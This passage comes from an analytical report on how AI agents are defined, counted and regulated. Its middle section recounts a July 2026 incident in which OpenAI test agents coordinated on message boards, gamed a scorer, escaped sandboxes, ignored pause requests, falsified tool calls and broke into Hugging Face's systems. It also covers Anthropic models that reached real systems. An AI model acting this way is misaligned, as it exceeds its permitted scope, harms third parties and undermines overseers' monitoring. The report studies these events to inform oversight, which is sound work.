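The index's other criteria were unrelated to agency. A product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming expertise. It also needed either public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub) or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry or transparency initiatives. If a large company and an obscure start-up sold identical agents, the index might include only the large company's. A product's absence therefore doesn't mean that Staufer and colleagues thought it wasn't an agent.

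Staufer and colleagues required products to be general-purpose, so they left out GitHub Copilot as a tool for coding only. They included its close competitor Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertises for coding, because it can do many other tasks by writing code. Developers don't seem to make this distinction. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey report from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, GitHub Copilot was the most popular choice for single-agent work, at 65 per cent, ahead of Claude Code at 50 per cent.

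The second edition used stricter criteria to study fewer products in more depth, so the fall from 67 entries to 30 doesn't mean there were fewer agents. One entry can also cover many agents. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which customers build their own agents. A single product can operate at several levels of autonomy. Claude Code ranges from level 1, when the user has it only make plans, to level 4, when the user lets it act without approval.

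### What the index found about the products

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135. Only four products had safety reports on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all the products relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A buyer may therefore find a detailed report on the model but nothing on the product built around it.

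These figures measure what companies publish, which may be less than what they do. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

Responsibility is also hard to trace on the business platforms. When a company uses HubSpot's Breeze to build an agent, HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the agent, and the company can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither side fully controls.

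Outsiders would have trouble counting these agents too. Only seven of the 30 products publish stable technical details that let websites recognise them. Six appear to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, often with home or local internet addresses. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, which lets websites check where they came from. An online shop's owner might therefore know that the shop had 10,000 visits in a day, but not how many came from agents, or whether 50 agent visits came from one agent or 50 different ones.

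### Why a model provider can't count its customers' agents

A company that runs the model should be in a better position than a shop owner, because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic tried to use this position in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The study used data from Claude Code and from the public interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

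The researchers could follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. For the API, they had "no reliable way" to link separate requests into sessions, so they sampled 998,481 tool calls and studied each one individually. They could see the instructions and conversation that came with a call, but not how a series of calls fitted together.

Providers have difficulty telling which requests belong together because the customer's scaffold keeps track of this, and the provider doesn't need to know. Anthropic could try to match requests that repeat the same conversation, but this would often fail because a sub-agent starts with a fresh context, a scaffold may shorten a long conversation history, and thousands of separate runs may open with identical instructions.

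Claude Code is different because Anthropic also supplies the scaffold, the software around the model. The same models handle both kinds of traffic, but Anthropic can follow an agent's work only where it controls the scaffold. This is direct evidence that agents are hard to isolate in practice, even for a company that sees all of the model's inputs and outputs.

The Anthropic example is weaker evidence about what an agent is. A telephone company may know how many calls it carried but not how many people spoke, and those people are still separate individuals. But the example is a problem for the view that an observer could find the agent by looking at the model alone. Anthropic knows which weights handled each request, so it can easily count agents if the agent is the weights, though the count will be very small. If the agent is instead an instance with its record, customers hold most of the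 information needed to count it.

Sampling by tool call also gives too much weight to work that takes long sequences of calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. Nearly half the calls in its sample came from software engineering, but that figure doesn't show what share of agents write software. If a coding task took 20 calls on average and any other task took 5, a thousand coding calls would represent 50 tasks and a thousand other calls would represent 200. Coding would then make up half the calls but only a fifth of the tasks.

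A tool call doesn't prove that the action was carried out. One group of calls in the sample involved cryptocurrency trading, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any software had made the trades. Some of the calls that looked most dangerous, such as those for stealing access keys, were probably safety tests.

### Length of work and human approval

For Claude Code, the researchers measured turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

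Anthropic points out that the length of a turn is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner. Sub-agents also shorten turns, because two of them working in parallel for ten minutes produce a ten-minute turn, not a twenty-minute one. The mix of users also affects turn length. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so newcomers with smaller tasks may explain part of the change.

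The rise over the autumn was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. The researchers infer that people were using less autonomy than the models could already handle. They compare the 99.9th percentile of turn length with an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, while turn length is the time the software ran. A model might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure unused ability.

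The study's findings on supervision are more informative:

| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but stepped in more often while Claude was working. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of supervision. The figures fit that interpretation, but they also fit a simpler one, that experienced users attempt harder tasks and have more to correct. Claude Code no longer asks for approval by default, as it did during the study, so a repeat of the study could find less manual approval even if users' trust in the product had not changed.

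Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

On Anthropic's API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex goals (67 per cent of calls) than for simple ones (87 per cent). Claude made all these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. However, a customer's employees might review an action later in software that Anthropic can't see, so the figures could also be too low.

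Despite its similar title, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a different method, which is to score the code that runs an agent without having the agent perform any tasks. This is cheaper and safer than watching the agent work, and it avoids the problem of linking requests. But scoring code can't show how often users interrupt the agent or whether they read what they approve.

### Products that their sellers call agents

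A count of agents can also go up because companies use the word more freely. *The AI Agent Index* found many customer-service products described as "agentic" that didn't meet its criteria. It judged Talkdesk, Vonage AI Virtual Assistant and IBM WatsonX, among others, to be no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o.

This shows that sellers use the word more widely than the compilers did, but finding out how many sellers simply renamed older software would require comparing each product before and after the change. For example, the second edition includes IBM watsonx Orchestrate, possibly because IBM had added abilities in the meantime, because the new criteria were easier for it to meet, or because the two entries refer to different parts of the same product family.

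A product can also become more agentic without changing its name. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 as a chatbot and later gained tools that let it act on websites. Sorting products by name would miss this change. It would also record a change where a company had only relabelled a chatbot as an agent.

Relabelling matters most for surveys, since respondents usually rely on what a product is called. If a supplier renamed its chatbot an agent, a manager could truthfully report that the company had started using agents, even though it was using the same software in the same way.

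### Surveys of people and companies

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, presents figures on uptake as descriptive only. It cites a Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 people, in which about half of respondents used AI agents at work or planned to. The survey defined agents as autonomous software that operates "with minimal to no direct human intervention", according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. Another 38 per cent had no plans to use agents, and the rest used AI only for suggestions and autocompletion.

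The wording of the question made a large difference. In the same survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 84 per cent said they used or planned to use "AI tools". Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow changed the question for 2026 to "AI tools or AI agents", so the answers can't show whether the use of agents in particular has grown.

A later survey by JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, produced a much higher figure, with 90 per cent of professional developers using coding agents at work at least weekly and 68 per cent daily. Some of the difference probably reflects real growth, since JetBrains ran its survey in mid-2026. But JetBrains counted only current users, surveyed only professional developers and asked about coding agents, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the two results.

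The OECD paper also cites a 920 per cent rise, roughly a tenfold increase, in the number of GitHub repositories that use agent frameworks such as AutoGPT between early 2023 and mid-2025. A repository is a folder of code, which may hold a working product or an abandoned experiment. The first agent index leaves out AutoGPT, classing it as a framework rather than an agent.

Other surveys ask about organisations. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share stayed at 22 per cent among respondents from smaller organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey had 1,719 responses, and only 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling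 agents in IT, the most common department, and 3 per cent in manufacturing. An organisation can therefore count as scaling agents even if most of its staff never use one.

A research report from Anthropic, which sells agents, gives a higher figure, with 57 per cent of organisations using them for work with several stages. Both results could be right, because "scaling" suggests that an organisation has moved beyond a trial, while one that uses agents for multi-stage work might still be running a trial.

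Official statistics give lower figures even for AI in general. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2 per cent of all firms and 52.0 per cent of large firms used any kind of AI in 2025. The McKinsey survey probably reached a different kind of organisation, which would explain how 22 per cent of its smaller organisations could be scaling agents a year later. It classes organisations with up to $1 billion in revenue as "smaller", including many that most people would call large.

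### One deployment, six counts

Suppose a company gives one coding product to 1,000 developers, and one day each developer starts three sessions. Each session starts one sub-agent and includes 20 tool calls in total.

| Unit | Count | Where this unit appears |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | The two agent indexes |
| Organisation | 1 | Tinkoff and colleagues, through the people who answer |
| User | 1,000 | The surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains |
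| Session | 3,000 | The Claude Code part of Anthropic's study |
| Instance | 6,000 | None of these studies |
| Tool call | 60,000 | The API part of Anthropic's study |

We can convert one count into another here only because the example specifies how the developers work. The published studies don't include the ratios needed to do this. A later Anthropic study comes closer, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but these are sample sizes, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how many sessions a typical person runs.

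Counting agents that run at the same time is also complicated. OpenAI reports that its researchers often use coding agents in concurrent sessions, so there can be more agents at work than people using them. If a company announced that it had 30,000 agents running at once, it could mean 30,000 sessions, or 3,000 sessions with nine sub-agents each. The count might also include sessions that were open but waiting for somebody to reply. None of these figures would be comparable with McKinsey's 40 per cent, which would stay the same if every company in the survey doubled its number of agents.

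### What a complete log would leave open

Better records would solve some of these problems. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose that every request carry an identifier for its instance and a link to the instance that started it. With these, Anthropic could reconstruct its customers' sessions and measure how long their agents worked, what permissions they had and when a person stepped in.

Even a complete log of the login repair wouldn't show whether the developer was part of the agent, because it would record the same approval keystroke whether we call it outside supervision or an internal step.

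Anthropic concludes that the autonomy of an agent in use is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". This conclusion is about how independently the agent works, so it does not support the system-level conception of what an agent is. An employee's independence also depends on their manager and on company rules, but that does not make the manager part of the employee.

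## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach described at different levels

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a specified software flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate each run, but many runs could reach the same internal service for installing software, and agents began leaving messages for one another there. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Investigators had much fuller records than ordinary usage logs, including most of the agents' written reasoning, but they still described the intruder in several ways.

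### What the reports treat as the actor

Hugging Face, which first saw the attack from outside, blamed "an autonomous AI agent" on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two weeks later, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) still referred to "the agent" in the singular. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, attributed the incident to a combination of its models.

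Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts each run as one agent. About 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report variously calls the actor models, agents and workloads, and describes the breach as the first known case of an unauthorised attack by an "automated agent collective".

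Even counting runs took some work. The agents chose their own names, and one accidentally posted under another agent's name. Another agent found messages it had sent but did not remember, because a reset had erased part of its history. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the runs that produced them and concluded that a name usually belonged to a single run.

### Single instances

At the lowest level, the breach is a series of actions by individual instances. One was stuck on a task and posted the first request for help on what became the main message board. Another found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. This description also shows how the instances differed. Wijk and colleagues found one that, in its reasoning, called the activity malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another kept using its stolen access but avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines.

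It doesn't explain why hundreds of instances behaved so similarly. Removing any one instance might have made little difference, since other agents had set up a separate board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI also reports that two agents independently gained full control of the machines hosting their sandboxes.

The obvious remedy is to monitor every run and stop those in which agents misbehave. OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI can't rely on agents to report one another. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

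### The group on the message board

Describing the instances as a group explains how they divided up the work. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Agents also announced plans and let others object. One asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

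Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and would produce results only after those agents' runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues point out that a lone agent couldn't have learned anything from some of these experiments. The experiments are the best evidence in the reports that the group could do something no member could do alone.

The board came fairly close to being a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, with shared beliefs, a shared aim and the ability to act on them. When agents wanted to know why their test environments kept resetting, they first suspected memory errors. They dropped this explanation after others reported counterexamples, and then built a logging system to collect more data. Within hours they had also worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they shared a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject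 flags obtained by cheating. Most of the group's later work, including much of the attack, was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

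When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't take part, but at most 53 of those came from this established group. The rest had arrived later or had already left, so their absence is a weaker objection to treating the whole system as an agent than it seems. A company can also still be an agent when some of its employees are away or refuse an assignment.

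Shared weights alone don't explain how the agents acted together. A thousand copies of a calculator give the same answer without making a group decision, but instances of the same model took on different jobs in the attack, and participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way in. Those changes depended on what the agents read on the board. The agents also didn't all have the same weights, since about 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Having similar weights may explain why agents understood one another's cryptic messages so quickly, as Wijk and colleagues suggest.

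There is a reasonable case that the teams that shared plans and obeyed vetoes were group agents for a few days, and a weaker one that the board as a whole was. Both are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

At this level, the remedy is to close the channels between runs and train agents to distrust messages from unverified sources. OpenAI had already closed one channel by accident on 6 July, when it rebuilt the software service after an outage and erased an earlier message board. Agents had made new boards by 8 July.

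### One trained model

The quick return of the message boards suggests that the model's tendency to create them didn't depend on any particular conversation. OpenAI looked for the source of this tendency in the internal model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward.

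During one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behaviour generalised from training in which models were allowed to work together, which would explain why instances with no shared history behaved alike.

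The model's training doesn't explain why most agents didn't use the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, on several models, and only about 1,200 used it. Agents running the internal model were more likely to use it when they were allowed more reasoning.

The remedy here is to retrain or withdraw the model. OpenAI locked away the internal model's weights and stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Withdrawing one model wouldn't have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software service.

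### The evaluation set-up

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and let some agents run for days.

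The software around the model seems to have mattered a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt used in its products. (Its report calls this the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another.)

A hundredfold reduction in the share of runs that attempt a break-in could still leave a problem at this scale. If 5 per cent of 20,000 runs would otherwise have attempted one, the reduction would still leave ten that did, and a single run was enough to start the main message board.

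The set-up doesn't explain why agents responded to an impossible task by attacking another company. They could have left the task unsolved. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on.

The remedy is to fix the test and its sandbox, but which part of the test to fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most were interested in both. Keeping solutions off the internet would address the search for solutions. Explaining the scoring rules might have removed the agents' reason to investigate the scorer,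 although they could then have submitted flags they had obtained by cheating.

### The company

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

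Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the significance of the message board.

This account explains why the tests continued, which wasn't any agent's decision. It leaves out how the attack developed, and it would be much the same if a single program had carried out the attack. No employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The remedy is to give particular people the authority and the duty to stop a test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Questions of liability also most naturally concern the company, because a message board can't be sued.

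The independent evidence is weakest at this level. The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the agents' actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark, which OpenAI had asked them to include. They did not assess whether the company's safeguards or its own investigation were adequate, because both were outside the agreed scope. Their report therefore provides little evidence about whether the company was at fault.

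### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

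The evaluation set-up explains more of what happened here. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but misconfigured test environments gave the models access to real systems. With only six runs, there is also little for a group-level description to explain. The choice of model still made a difference. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. Correcting the configuration would prevent the same accident, but it wouldn't explain those differences.

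### What a single case can establish

The five descriptions of the Hugging Face breach are compatible. The impossible tasks, the persistent model, the shared message board and the decision to resume testing may all have been necessary, in which case changing any one of them would have prevented the breach. People are likely to emphasise the cause they can change. A training team can change the rewards, for example, while a security team can close the channel.

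The choice of level therefore changes the diagnosis and the remedy. But the same transcripts are compatible with both the individual-agent and system-level conceptions of the agent, so the reports can't show which is correct.

Investigators could learn how much each part contributed to the breach by keeping better records and repeating the test with the message board blocked, with only solvable tasks, or with a different model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't repeat it with the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Their records also had gaps, and agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. Even with better evidence, we would still have to decide what we require of an agent before calling the instances, the group or the model the agent.

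## Definitions in law and official guidance

Few laws define an AI agent, although a court must decide whose agent caused damage before it can order anyone to pay for it. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven frameworks, including ones from the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, and find no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Most existing laws cover agents under a broader term such as "AI system" and place duties on the people who make or use them.

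### Model and system in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't define an agent either. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think the omission was deliberate. A law that covers AI systems in general doesn't need a new definition each time engineers change how they build those systems.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers for companies, calls the line between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving". It reports broad agreement that an agent must take in input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment. This is close to Russell and Norvig's textbook definition, and a thermostat would meet it too. But the Commission doesn't use it as a legal test. It relies on two definitions already in the Act:

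- An AI system is a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.
- A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

In the login repair, the weights would normally be a general-purpose model, and the product the developer uses would be an AI system. Nannini and colleagues describe these as two separate regulatory objects. The company that trained the model and the company that built the product have different duties, even if they have never dealt with each other directly.

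The Commission says an agent will "typically" be an AI system, because agents usually have some form of interface, and an interface is a component of a system. In a coding agent, for example, the interface is the window where the developer types requests and approves edits. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent is always a system and never a model.

The Commission won't say "always" because people use "agent" for different kinds of things. A company might train a model to produce tool calls, publish only the weights, and advertise them as an agent. Without an interface or a loop, the weights probably aren't an AI system. If the model is general-purpose, its developer still has duties under the Act. If it does one narrow job, it may fall outside the definitions of both an AI system and a general-purpose model until somebody builds a product with it. This gap is probably small, since the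 weights can't do anything until then.

The Act attributes autonomy to models as well as systems, although its split between the two resembles the view that a model becomes an agent only with a scaffold around it. A general-purpose model faces stricter duties if it poses "systemic risk", either because its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or because the Commission designates it. According to the Commission, the model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive in that designation. Measuring them requires a scaffold, so the result may depend partly on software that the model's developer didn't write.

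### Providers, deployers and the use of a system

The Act's two main roles are the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. One company can hold both roles, as a bank would if it built an agent for its own staff.

How much either of them has to do depends mostly on what the system is for. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories of use and list the rules that each would trigger. They argue that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is little help in determining which rules apply. The rules depend instead on the field an agent works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect.

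A coding agent mainly has to meet the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026 to systems that interact with people or generate content. If its code goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act applies as well. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, and its provider will have much heavier duties. The Commission gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk rules.

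The two agents could have the same weights and nearly the same scaffold, so the law treats them differently because of their use, not because one is more of an agent. Some prohibitions apply regardless of use, such as those on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

All this may change. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", and Nannini and colleagues relied partly on draft technical standards, most of which were still confidential.

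### AI agents and agentic AI

Some public bodies give "AI agent" and "agentic AI" different meanings. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* summarises the distinction drawn in the organisation's February 2026 report. An AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex aims together over long periods with minimal supervision. Osmond and Jego report that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly reserves "agentic AI" for an orchestrator that coordinates several sub-agents.

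Under the OECD's distinction, the login repair could be classed as the work of an AI agent or as agentic AI. If the sub-agent is an agent, there are two coordinated agents, which suggests agentic AI. If it is a search tool, there is only one AI agent. The repair took a few minutes and a person approved the edit, so it does not fit well with the rest of the OECD's description of agentic AI.

The OECD's description combines the number of agents, the length of the work and the amount of supervision, which can vary separately. For example, a single agent might work unsupervised for a week. A regulator concerned about weak supervision would do better to ask about supervision directly.

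The OECD also calls agentic AI a "socio-technical paradigm", meaning that its value comes partly from interaction with people, institutions and other agents. Of these official texts, this comes closest to the wider system-level conception, in which people are part of the system. But an agent can depend on people without including them, as a shop depends on its customers.

Other bodies describe agents more loosely. Darous, at the French data protection authority, found no generally accepted definition, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), acknowledges that there is no legal one. Osmond and Jego quote early ICO guidance that describes agentic AI as combining a language model with other tools and being able to plan, reason, act and learn. This description includes the tools as well as the model. NIST's framework for managing AI risk has no separate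 entry for agents and defines an AI system much as the EU does.

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues defined "full autonomy" as the fifth level of the automation scale in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. They distinguished this from a system that changes its own goals or field of use without outside control, which they called science fiction. Three months later, OpenAI's agents spent days trying to find out how a scorer worked, a goal that nobody had given them. The agents had arguably adopted it as a means to the goal they already had, so whether they are a counterexample depends on what counts as changing a goal.

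### "Agent" in existing American law

In American law, an agent is ordinarily a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, and can legally bind them. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a computer program is not an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

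The rule that a program isn't a legal agent mostly works against the company using the program. An employer can sometimes escape responsibility for an employee who goes off on business of their own, but it is much harder to make that argument about a tool. In 2024, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

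Other areas of law use the word differently. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling hiring software was the employer's agent. A lawyer and an engineer looking at the same events may therefore identify different agents.

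According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The statute doesn't determine which of several companies should pay.

### Bills in the US Congress

Several recent bills concern agents specifically. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. It was still only a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it in November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out who would be liable, though it gives no definition of an agent:

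- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill would place no liability on the agents themselves, so the headline is misleading. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that "at the end of the day, they're a product".

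The bill is meant to address a gap in the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires someone to have broken in intentionally or knowingly, so it may not cover a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

MeriTalk's summary does not make clear whether the agent or its operator has to be reckless. If it is the agent, a court would have to decide whether software can disregard a risk, which is much like asking whether a model has the beliefs and intentions in Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger definition. Hawley's own description supports reading it as the operator, which would avoid that difficulty, since he wrote that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way".

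The developer's duty raises the question of whether "agent" means the model or the whole product. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face breach, the harness and system prompt strongly affected how often its model tried to break into infrastructure. If "agent" means the model, its developer has reason to know about hacking that appears only in somebody else's harness, but if it means the whole product, the developer could say it had never seen that agent.

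Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses large websites' ability to keep out software working for their customers. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), formally introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. It would let people choose a "custodial user agent" to deal with large online platforms for them. It defines the term as a software-based agent "expressly authorized by a user" to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

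Whether software meets this definition depends on its relationship with a person. If the user withdraws permission, the software is no longer a custodial user agent, although its code hasn't changed. The definition also makes permissions part of what the software is, whereas most engineers treat them as a setting.

Descriptions of the bill differ slightly on who would have the duties. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) lists among the bill's aims that "AI agents act with a duty of loyalty to their user", and Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes that agents would owe duties to consumers. But the bill also defines the companies that offer such agents, and DLA Piper discusses the duties as belonging to those companies. Software has no money to pay a fine, so in practice the duties would have to fall on the company. In Goodman's example,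 a customer who shopped on Amazon with Alexa, Amazon's own assistant, would be entitled to have it act in her interests, and Amazon would have to make sure that it did.

A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and shutting off agents on a network. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported the bill in September, after the Hugging Face breach. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes one of the bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, who compares the bill to requiring number plates on cars. An organisation would have to be able to "find every agent on their network", including agents hidden in software bought from other companies. The organisation would also need a rule for counting agents. A register that listed only products would miss a thousand instances of one product, and a register of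 instances might be out of date within minutes.

The older AI LEAD Act does not use the word "agent". Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the bill covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or help people make them. The software can work on its own or be part of a bigger product. Injured people could sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn, and deployers over misuse or unauthorised modifications.

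| Text | What it covers | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems and, separately, general-purpose models | Providers of models; providers and deployers of systems |
| OECD report | AI agents, and agentic AI made of several coordinated agents | Nobody: it is descriptive |
| EDPS description | Agentic AI as an orchestrator with sub-agents | Nobody: it isn't binding |
| ICO description | Language models integrated with other tools | Nobody: it adds no legal definition |
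| NIST risk framework | AI systems with varying levels of autonomy | Nobody: organisations choose whether to use it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | AI agents involved in hacking | Operators and developers |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | Software that a user has authorised to deal with large platforms | Companies that offer such agents, and the platforms |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Agents on an organisation's network | NIST, which would write the standards |
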